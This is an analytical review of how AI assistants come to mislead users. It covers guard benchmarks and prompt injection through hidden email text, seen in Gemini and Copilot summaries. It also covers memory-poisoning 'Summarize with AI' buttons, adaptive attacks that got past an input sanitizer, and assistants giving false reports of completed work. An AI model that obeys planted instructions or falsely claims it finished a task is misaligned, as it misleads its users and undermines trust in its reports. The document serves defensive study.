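A rate of zero sometimes follows from how the rate is defined. Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with two other guards on τ²-bench by counting the runs in which a call that broke LeanGuard's own policy took effect. LeanGuard scored 0.0%, and unguarded assistants scored 2.0%. They point out that their result holds by construction, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has admitted. The zero confirms that the mechanism worked, but the rate doesn't count false replies.

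Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use a stricter test that does not depend on how susceptible a particular model is to attack. They assume that the attacker controls every tool call the assistant proposes, and check whether the policy restricting those calls allows any sequence that would complete the attack. A separate language model writes this policy for each task before the assistant starts, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. For example, if the user wants to refund whoever sent her money last week, the policy can require the assistant to list her transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

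Sapien's policies rule out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% of those in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. So even among attacks made through tool calls, 5% to 7% remain possible in AgentDojo and 15% to 38% in Toolathlon. In Toolathlon, a simple list of permitted tools rules out only about half as many attacks as Sapien does.

The assistant's final reply falls outside this analysis because Tiffany and colleagues define a policy as a test on the sequence of tool calls and their results. They also exclude attacks that persuade an assistant to stop working or refuse a task, because these produce no unauthorised call. Sapien can ask a language model whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a document, but that check applies to text the assistant sends through a tool.

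### Larger models and text-only goals

The Qwen models are small by current standards, and a larger model might resist more of these attacks, although size did not reliably help within the Qwen group. Text-only attacks succeeded most often against the 9-billion-parameter model (57.0% without LeanGuard and 48.3% with it) and least often against the 0.8-billion-parameter model (21.3% and 14.8%). The largest model fell in between.

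Chen and colleagues tested much stronger models without LeanGuard. The table gives their results for indirect attacks, in which the user is honest. The first three goals match categories that LeanGuard did not eliminate in the Qwen tests.

| Model | Misstated policy | Request for payment details | Request for unneeded personal data | Deception about travel options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.9% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% |
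| GPT-5.2 | 47.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.6% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each travel figure comes from only 15 tasks. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the attacker had practised on GPT-5.1, and attacks tuned to one model may work better on related models. Gemini's high rates show that these attacks can also work on another company's model. The software around a model also affects the results. In OpenClaw, a different agent framework, Claude Opus 4.6 misstated policy in 10.5% of runs and asked for unneeded personal data in 13.3%.

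An assistant could deceive a traveller about her options entirely in its reply, for example by hiding the cheapest flight or inflating a hotel's rating. Yet no such attack appears among those that still succeeded under LeanGuard. This is probably because DTap's program counts the deception only after the assistant has made a booking, which the read-only policy prevented. If so, a run would count as safe even if the assistant hid the cheapest flight and the traveller then booked a more expensive one herself.

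Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on one medical goal. When the user told it outright to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to, it complied in 66.7% of cases, compared with an average of roughly 47% across all the assistants. By contrast, a plain instruction to collect unnecessary personal data from patients never worked on any of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treat an instruction to override an allergy as a plausible clinical judgment.

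Newer models may do better. In OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with GPT-5.5. But these rates combine text and actions, and neither study ran a frontier model behind an action firewall. If a firewall reduced GPT-5.4's rate of misstated policies by a quarter, as it did the success rate of text-only attacks on the Qwen models, about 43% of attempts to make GPT-5.4 misstate a policy would still succeed.

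## Misleading reports planted in what the assistant reads

An outsider who controls part of what an assistant reads can mislead its user in three ways:

- by giving the assistant an instruction,
- by making a false statement that contains no instruction, or
- by supplying true statements, selected or slanted so that they leave a wrong impression.

The workshop owner's invoice can illustrate each of them, with only the added material changing between versions. In every version, she asks her assistant what she has to pay after the weekend, and her mailbox contains the timber supplier's genuine invoice, payable to the account ending in 4417.

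| What the outsider adds | What the assistant replies | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|
| A newsletter with a hidden line telling the assistant to give the supplier's account as the one ending in 9082 | "Pay your timber supplier 4,800 euros by Friday. The account ends in 9082." | No |
| A polite note from a lookalike address, saying that the supplier has changed banks and now uses the account ending in 9082 | "Pay your timber supplier 4,800 euros by Friday. The account ends in 9082." | No |
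| Three reminders from the supplier itself, which give the amount, the due date and the interest on late payment but leave out a credit of 600 euros that it granted her last month | "Your timber supplier has sent three reminders about its invoice for 4,800 euros, due Friday. The account ends in 4417." | Yes, but she owes only 4,200 euros |

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the source it reports on. The hidden line makes the reply unfaithful, because none of the messages contshows the supplier moving to the account ending in 9082. An assistant that ignored the line would have named the right account. The polite note contains that claim, so an assistant can report it faithfully and still mislead the owner. With the reminders, every sentence of the reply is faithful and true, but the owner still pays 600 euros too much.

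### Hidden instructions in email summaries

Hidden instructions are the best documented of these methods, though much of the evidence comes from demonstrations. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on the email summaries in Google's Gemini for Workspace. A researcher had submitted it to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. The email contained an instruction in text that the mail program did not display. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini also received the hidden text, and it ended its summary by warning that the recipient's Gmail password was no longer safe and giving a phone number to call.

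The email needed no link or attachment, so an ordinary spam filter had little to detect. An action firewall would also have had nothing to block, since the harm would begin only when the user made the phone call. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but would still need recipients to ask for a summary and act on it.

This was a demonstration. *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) states that neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified report of anyone using the method against real users. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes its writer's own test of the method, which produced summaries that included links to active phishing sites.

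Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and to block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links would not have stopped the original demonstration, which used only a phone number, so protection against it depends on recognising the instruction. Johnivan lists other safeguards, including built-in reminders that keep the model to the user's task and notices that tell users when Gemini has countered an attack. He adds that some of Google's safeguards were reportedly not yet fully in place in July 2025.

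Eight months later, a security company found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026) describes tests in three places where a user can ask for a summary of an email, with mixed results:

- **The "Summarize" button in Outlook** refused to summarise an email with a blunt planted instruction. When the email was longer and more natural, the button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text.
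- **The chat pane beside the message** usually ignored the instruction or refused to continue, but followed it in some email programs.
- **Copilot in Teams** was the most likely to give a normal summary and then add the attacker's text.

Permiso reports no success rates. It notes that users think of all three as Copilot and use whichever one answers them. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may then try Teams and receive the planted text there.

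In one test, the attacker's text was a false security alert with a link. In another, Copilot began to look up recent Teams messages and put what it found into the attacker's link, so a click could send internal information to the attacker. Even without a leak, the alert's text alone can cause harm by persuading the user to call a number or change a password.

Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of the report in January and finished distributing its fixes on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, mentions phishing but rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as low, so its severity score reflects the leak much more than the false alert. The researchers stressed that their findings did not indicate widespread exploitation, according to *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*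 (Underhill, 2026).

There is also evidence that attackers use this method. Barracuda, which sells email security, described attacks with malicious prompts hidden inside benign-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). In October 2026, it published an analysis of a phishing campaign that targeted the reader and the assistant with the same message. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the sample, which looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. The reader saw a password-protected attachment with the password in the message. If the reader overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent.

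Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino describes what the hidden text could do but does not report any summary that it changed. The case shows that attackers try this, but not how often they succeed. Another of Barracuda's real-world examples is an invoice email very similar to the workshop's. It contained a hidden instruction for the summarising assistant to add a false priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, which could lead an employee to wire money to the attacker.

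### Instructions that arrive as the user's own prompt

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The method begins with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction to its memory, it can influence later, unrelated conversations. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company it was told to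 remember, and the finance chief's firm commits millions to a contract.

The prompts were real, and all came from legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. The buttons can be made with free tools, whose makers advertise the buttons as a way to get cited by AI systems. But Microsoft counted attempts, not altered replies. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases testers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

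An input filter that cleans tool results would not receive this kind of instruction, because the instruction reaches the assistant as the user's request. Defences such as ROPE and CapLite, which trust what the user types, would also trust it. The user clicked the button, but she probably never read the whole prompt.

The practice can also slant replies long after the instruction is planted. Once the assistant has a favoured supplier in memory, it may write only true things about that supplier but fail to mention a better one. The search results it used for the reply would look normal, since the instruction came from a page the user visited weeks earlier. Microsoft adds that many of the websites have comment sections, so an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also give extra weight to strangers' comments.

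### A false phone number

One case with an identified victim involved a false statement and, as far as anyone has reported, no instruction. Jacobs's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that in 2025 Alex Rivlin, a real estate broker in Las Vegas, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number so he could book a shuttle for a cruise. Google's AI Overview, the generated answer that can appear above the search results, gave him a number that belonged to scammers.

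The person who answered knew about shuttle services and fees. According to BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud*, Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. Fraudulent charges appeared on the card within a day. His card company blocked them only because he reached it in time, and Notebookcheck reports that he lost no money.

Scammers have planted false helpline numbers on websites for years. Each page lists a number just as a real company's page would, so a filter has no command to detect. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes the Washington Post's finding that scammers also used the same number to impersonate other cruise lines, and that it came up in ChatGPT. If Rivlin had asked a second assistant, it might have confirmed the wrong number. Android Authority describes another user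 who got a scammer's number when searching for how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking, though there is no report that this user paid.

An AI Overview answers a web search rather than managing a mailbox, but the failure is the same as with the note about the supplier's new bank.

### Harmless text as camouflage

Attackers have also tried to influence AI systems with material that is neither false nor phrased as an instruction. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports on phishing emails that the company Sublime Security found in 2026. One contained a hidden Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that so much innocent text would lead an AI-based spam filter to classify the whole email as harmless. Sublime's Luke Wescott saw a few dozen cases in one week, but had not seen the trick work.

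Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports a much larger figure of more than a million phishing emails with hidden padding of this kind. The padding targeted mail filters, including older ones that use no language model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often someone slants what an assistant reports to its user.

That would be hard to count in any case. The timber supplier's reminders look like ordinary business mail, and the supplier may not remember the credit. A researcher can search a million emails for hidden text, but she can't find a misleading omission without knowing what each sender left out.

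### The two-part filter of Bhagwatkar and colleagues

Before the assistant reads a message, a simple input filter can remove any text that the user cannot see. Figueroa and Barracuda both recommend this. The filter doesn't have to interpret what it removes, and if it detected every method of hiding text, it would stop the Gemini demonstration and remove the romance novel. An attacker would then have to write instructions where the recipient might notice them.

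The filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues built can remove visible instructions too, because it uses a language model to read the text. It works in two parts, one on each side of the tool:

1. The user gives the assistant a task, which the filter treats as trusted, and the assistant proposes a tool call.
2. The Tool-Input Firewall, also called the Minimizer, receives the task, a description of the tool and the proposed arguments. It removes private details that the tool does not need.
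3. The tool runs with the reduced arguments.
4. The Tool-Output Firewall, or Sanitizer, receives the task and the tool's result. Its prompt tells it to remove any injection that wants the assistant to do something unrelated to the task, while keeping the format and any personal information. It writes the result out again without the injection and gives a brief reason for its changes.
5. The assistant reads only the rewritten result, then proposes another call or replies to the user.

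The Minimizer protects against data theft and does little in the workshop, where the assistant mostly requests one message after another. The Sanitizer is the part that could affect the reply.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested both parts on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the assistant.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
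| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Minimizer | 18.15% | 70.01% | 50.03% |
| Sanitizer | 0.00% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| Both | 0.00% | 58.41% | 58.59% |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack, and adding the Minimizer only reduced the number of completed tasks. The Sanitizer also lowered task completion when nobody was attacking, but the size of the drop is less certain. The completion rate is 74.09% in the main results, about 9 percentage points below the undefended assistant, but 67.68% in an appendix, a drop of about 15 points. The Sanitizer repeatedly lowered completion in nine tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it had deleted necessary content in two of them and attribute the other seven to mistakes by the assistant.

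Because the rate was 0.00%, all 20 of AgentDojo's text-only attacks must also have failed. An input filter can therefore prevent a kind of misleading reply that an action firewall cannot, if the attacker uses an instruction.

### Weak attacks and a harder test

Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves warn against relying on this zero. They consider the attacks in current benchmarks weak because many use fixed phrases or conspicuous formatting that a language model easily recognises.

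They also found faults in the benchmarks they used. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the assistant's selection even when the assistant did not choose them, and counts any use of these tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the assistant choose its tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25% without any defence. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced the items and amounts on a bill that the assistant was supposed to pay, so no assistant could have completed the task, even if it resisted the attack. Correcting such faults raised GPT-4o's task completion under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, again without a defence.

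They then designed a harder attack with three stages and tried it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The benchmark's existing attacks never got past the Sanitizer. Templates that disguised the instruction as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that knew about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30.0%. PromptArmor, a rival filter, let through 75.5%.

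The few failures on InjecAgent, a third benchmark, are more relevant to false statements. The Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate there from 8.3% to 0.3%, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remainder to planted text that looked harmless in context. In one example, the user asks to read an email about a project, and the planted text is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. This could easily be what the email was about, and the Sanitizer has no good basis for removing it without more information about the user's affairs.

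### The three invoices after filtering

The Sanitizer would probably delete the hidden line from the newsletter in the owner's mail, but even this isn't certain. Its prompt targets instructions unrelated to the user's task, and a line about the supplier's account number is closely related to the owner's task of finding out what she has to pay. The false password warning in the Gemini demonstration should be easier to recognise, because it had no connection with the email the user wanted summarised.

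The polite note about the new bank would pass the Sanitizer because it contains no instruction to the assistant. The Sanitizer's designers could set it to delete every notice of changed bank details, but it would then delete honest notices too, and the owner might send money to an account that her supplier had closed. She would also never learn that somebody had tried to defraud her.

The three reminders would also pass, and they contain nothing the Sanitizer should delete. The owner needs to know about the credit, but a filter that only removes text cannot add that fact. The credit is in a message from last month, which the assistant never opened because she asked about the weekend. Even the repetition would be hard to detect, since the Sanitizer processes each tool result separately and its prompt does not include the earlier ones.

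Figueroa also suggests scanning the finished summary for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. That would have flagged Gemini's false warning, since a summary of an ordinary email would rarely contain a security warning. The scan would be less useful to Rivlin, who had asked for a phone number, or to the workshop owner, who needs an account number to pay her bill. For them, it would flag correct answers as often as false ones.

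### What a filter would need to know to judge truth

To judge the note about the new bank, a filter that also removed false statements would need a record of the supplier's account that the attacker could not have written. The owner's past payments would conflict with the note, but they would also do so if the supplier had really changed banks.

Checking the sender would expose the lookalike address, but not a fraud sent from a genuine mailbox. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a simulated attack of that kind. The attackers, who already had access to an employee's mailbox, used Copilot to learn how the company was organised and to draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. According to Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is*, the chief executive clicked the link in that email, which gave the attackers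 access to his account. Copilot then found a pending transfer of $247,500 in his mail, and the attackers wrote from his account to ask the finance team to change the bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the money.

In this controlled demonstration, the message deceived people directly, not through an assistant's summary. But it came from the right mailbox, referred to a real payment and matched the chief executive's usual tone, so a filter that judged messages by sender, context and style would have accepted it. Asking for confirmation by email would also have failed, because the attackers had set up a rule that diverted the finance team's replies away from the chief executive. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details. People handled the change in the simulation, so approval would have helped only if they had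 checked with him another way, such as by phone.

To check a customer service number, the filter would need a list that scammers cannot edit. Counting how many websites give the same number is unreliable, because scammers can post it on as many pages as they like. Notebookcheck warns that even searching for a scam number sometimes shows it as a legitimate company's line.

To catch the supplier's reminders, the filter would need more than a list of facts. It would have to look beyond the weekend's mail, find last month's credit and take into account that the owner wants to know what she owes, which differs from the amount on the invoice. To judge whether a recommendation of a cloud supplier was slanted, it would need information about the alternatives and what the buyer cares about. The filter would then be doing the work the user gave the assistant, and it could make the same mistakes.

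## Summaries that mislead without an attacker

An assistant can also mislead its user even when every message in the mailbox is honest. Its summary may add something, change something or leave out the part that mattered. An action firewall allows the assistant to read the messages, and an input filter has nothing to remove.

### Five errors from one paragraph

Suppose the timber supplier also makes varnish and sends the workshop owner this paragraph:

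> Last winter we tried our new varnish on 40 oak tabletops. After six months, 31 had no water marks. The other nine had stood next to radiators. The varnish takes three days to dry. Do not use it on surfaces that touch food. We can deliver 20 litres for 380 euros on 12 May.

| Error | What the assistant writes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The varnish has a five-year guarantee." | The supplier never mentioned a guarantee |
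| Distortion | "Twenty litres cost 830 euros." | The price is 380 euros |
| Omission | "After six months, 31 of 40 oak tabletops had no water marks. The varnish takes three days to dry, and 20 litres cost 380 euros." | The warning about food is missing |
| Overgeneralisation | "The varnish protects wood from water marks." | The supplier tested only oak tabletops, and nine of them had marks |
| Changed emphasis | "Nine of the 40 tabletops had water marks, although these had stood next to radiators and the other 31 had none." | The results are complete, but the failures now come first |

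Every sentence in the omission example is true, but the summary would mislead an owner who makes chopping boards. An owner who makes only garden benches would lose nothing. Whether an omission matters therefore depends on what the reader wants to do, whereas a price of 830 euros is wrong for every reader.

The missing warning is also harder to find than the invented guarantee and the wrong price. A reader will notice those two if she compares each sentence of the summary with the paragraph. To notice the warning, she has to go through the paragraph and look for anything the summary left out.

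### Apple's summaries of news alerts

iPhones can condense several alerts from one app into a single short notification. In December 2024, one of these notifications combined three stories from the BBC's news app. Two parts were accurate, but the third was a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. It complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

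Nobody had planted anything in the BBC's alerts, and the feature made no tool call, since it only shortened text already on the phone. The notification appeared under the BBC's name, which gave readers a reason to believe it. It left readers with a false belief about a real person and damaged the BBC's reputation. It is unknown whether any reader acted on it.

### News questions put to four assistants

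*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

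| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, so it is not a rate of false answers. A sourcing problem may be a claim that the cited page doesn't support or a missing source, and an answer without sources can be entirely true. Significant accuracy problems, the closest match to invention and distortion, affected 20% of answers. Significant gaps in context, the closest match to omission, affected 14%.

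One of Gemini's answers combined several of these faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment without saying it was satire. It also added words to a quotation from the segment and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Even if the quotation and link had been correct, a reader would still have taken a comedian's joke for Radio France's reporting.

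The rate of problems varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup. A death toll can change daily, so an assistant may correctly copy a figure from last week's article and still be wrong.

These assistants also had to choose which articles to use, so the figures include search errors as well as summarising errors. The figures are therefore not a good estimate of how often an assistant would misreport a mailbox it was told to read.

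The assistants had improved since a similar test that the BBC ran alone and published in February 2025. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the BBC's part of the new study. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5%. The EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone as a separate fault in a companion toolkit for developers. Readers may not discount that confidence, since just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

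The companies have replaced their models since mid-2025, so the percentages describe older products. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Broader claims than the scientists made

An overgeneralised summary is harder to spot than a wrong figure because it stays close to what the source said. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. In terms of the varnish test, a summary could

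- turn a result about a counted group into a claim about a whole category ("varnished tables resist water"),
- turn the past tense into the present ("the varnish prevents marks" instead of "prevented"), or
- turn a finding into advice ("use this varnish on dining tables").

The rate of overgeneralisation is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of original texts that already had one. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, as did 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote when simply asked to summarise them, so its rate was 45%. Depending on the prompt, the rate was 45–60% for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73% for Llama 3.3 70B and 26–67% for DeepSeek. The Claude models had the lowest rates, from −1% to 20%. A negative rate means that slightly fewer summaries than abstracts had a broad conclusion.

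Across the models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. For ChatGPT-4o, the number of such summaries rose from 65 to 80. A prompt to work step by step had no clear effect. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, made broad conclusions less likely, but people who use a chatbot through its ordinary website usually can't change it.

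Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' odds of a broad conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times the experts' odds. The ratio between the rates is smaller. If experts wrote broad conclusions in 40% of summaries, for instance, their odds would be about 0.67 and the models' odds about 3.2, which corresponds to a rate of 76%, less than twice the experts' rate. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so it is possible to shorten such a text without broadening its conclusions.

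Some of these changes would mislead nobody. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and the present tense is often a reasonable way to state a well-supported result. The danger is clearer when a summary drops a qualifier from a clinical finding. If a trial included only younger adults but the summary says the drug helps patients, a doctor may prescribe it to someone it does not suit.

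Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but their results varied among the newer models. Compared with the original abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.6 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 2.4 times as high for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also new at the time, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. They collected these newer results in March 2025, so the results don't establish whether today's models do better or worse.

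### Product reviews and the decision to buy

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether a changed emphasis affects what readers do. They first measured how often models change it. The texts were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the measure was the share of pairs whose labels differed:

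φ = (1/n) · Σ 1[f_c ≠ f_s],

where f_c is the label of the original text, f_s is the label of its summary, and the sum counts one for each of the n pairs in which they differ.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that four models changed the label in an average of 21.86% of cases. The average rose to 26.42% in the published version, which added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. These models changed the label more often despite being newer. Gemma, the larger of the two, changed it in 41.9% of the interviews, but it is still small compared with the models behind the leading assistants.

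Part of this is probably measurement error. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, up to 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% of pairs would differ even if no summary changed anything. The true figure should be lower, because a summary resembles its source and the two mistakes are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. But the two Llama models had rates of only about 15% on the Amazon reviews, so there is some doubt about how much their summaries really changed.

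A summary can also change a review's sentiment label without misleading anyone. One reviewer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and low price, complained about its storage, and returned it. GPT-3.5's summary briefly mentioned the good points and kept most of the complaints, and the label changed from neutral to negative. A shopper might well consider that summary fair, since the reviewer returned the tablet.

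Another measure is how often summaries neglect the middle of a text. Alessa and colleagues split each original into three equal parts and used a separate model to score how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its score for the beginning exceeded its score for the middle by more than 0.05. The published version reports this bias in 10.12% of cases. In a review, the neglected middle may contain a fault the buyer should know about. In a news interview, neglecting the middle is less clearly an error, because a good summary has to leave something out and the important remarks may come early.

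Alessa and colleagues then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or models' summaries of them and decide whether to buy products such as headsets and radios. In every chosen example, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Participants chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading the summaries and in 52% after reading the originals. The researchers told their peer reviewers that participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

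This is good evidence that a large change of emphasis can affect a choice, though participants only said what they would do and did not spend their own money. The experiment did not include accurate summaries of the same length, so part of the effect may have come from shortening the reviews.

*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, opens by saying that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. The figures were 84% for the summary and 52% for the review, which is a difference of 32 percentage points but a relative increase of 62%. The opening sentence also omits that the researchers chose extreme examples, which the announcement explains only further down. Peters and Chin-Yee studied this kind of overgeneralization in chatbot summaries, but a person presumably wrote the announcement.

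Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing the errors, and none worked in every case. When they told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment, its rate of changed labels on Amazon reviews rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. Making negative words less likely during writing lowered the rate to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

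### Summaries of many reviews

Shops and booking sites usually summarise all of a product's reviews at once, which gives the software more freedom in what it emphasises. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries were on average 0.23 points more positive than the reviews on its sentiment scale. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews, where a traveller has the least other information. In Alessa and colleagues' Amazon tests, however, the most common change made a positive review neutral, so models do not always make a product look better.

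Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in a working paper that Amazon's review summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out recurring themes, and fake reviews create these because they resemble one another. Fake reviewers planted the false content, but the summary gives it more influence than the number of fakes would justify. It could do the same with honest reviews that happen to use similar words.

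### From an error to a harmful act

A summary does harm only if it contains an error, the reader relies on it, and acting on it leaves her worse off. The news and science studies measured errors but did not track what readers did. Alessa and colleagues also measured decisions, but only for selected examples.

Their figures allow a rough estimate for product reviews. In the earlier version, each of the four models turned about 4% of the Amazon reviews from neutral or negative to positive. If each of these summaries had the effect found in the experiment, summaries would change the decision in about 1.3% of readings (0.04 × 0.32). That is probably too high for this kind of error, since the examples in the experiment were extreme. The estimate also leaves out good products that shoppers reject because of a lukewarm summary, and any false detail that doesn't affect the tone. Alessa and colleagues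 acknowledge that they don't know how often a changed summary changes behaviour.

The studies also did not test what people would have done without a summary. The *Journal Watch* experts wrote their summaries for other doctors to rely on, which sets a higher standard than a busy doctor would meet by skimming the same article. The participants who read original reviews had one review to read, whereas a shopper may have hundreds. The workshop owner, going through nine messages before work on Monday, might also miss the line about food. To find out whether the summary leaves her better or worse off, researchers would have to give two groups the same messages and the same few minutes, provide only one group with summaries, and compare their decisions.

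Even if the two groups made the same number of mistakes, the pattern could differ. People who skim a page of reviews tend to miss different things, but everyone who relies on the same published summary misses whatever it left out.

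## False reports about the assistant's own work

An assistant can also misreport its own actions. This is harder for the user to catch than a bad summary, because she can open the supplier's email but usually can't see the assistant's tool calls. If the assistant falsely tells the workshop owner that it forwarded the timber invoice to her bookkeeper, she has no reason to forward it herself.

### Two judgements about the same task

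A false completion report claims finished work when the state of the system shows otherwise. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define such a report with two yes-or-no judgements. Let x be the user's request, τ the record of everything the assistant did, and R its final report. Then

- φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the record supports that the assistant completed the request as required, and 0 if it does not, and
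- φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if it does not.

The report is unfaithful when φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R), which can only mean 0 and 1.

| What happened to the invoice | What the assistant replies | φ_exec | φ_report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant forwarded it | "I have forwarded the invoice." | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| The firewall denied the call | "I could not forward the invoice." | 0 | 0 | Faithful |
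| The firewall denied the call | "I have forwarded the invoice." | 0 | 1 | False completion report |
| The assistant forwarded it | "I could not forward the invoice." | 1 | 0 | Wrong, but outside the definition |

The words "as required" matter when, for example, the owner asks about the repair terms in her lease and the assistant can't open the file. If it answers from a typical lease it found online, its report is faithful only if it tells her that it used that lease instead of hers.

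A report can also hide unfinished work without saying anything false. Suppose the assistant opens six of the owner's nine messages and lists the one bill it found. It doesn't claim to have read all nine, but she will probably assume it did. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, treats silence as concealment only if the assistant left out an important fact it had and the user would reasonably be misled in that context.

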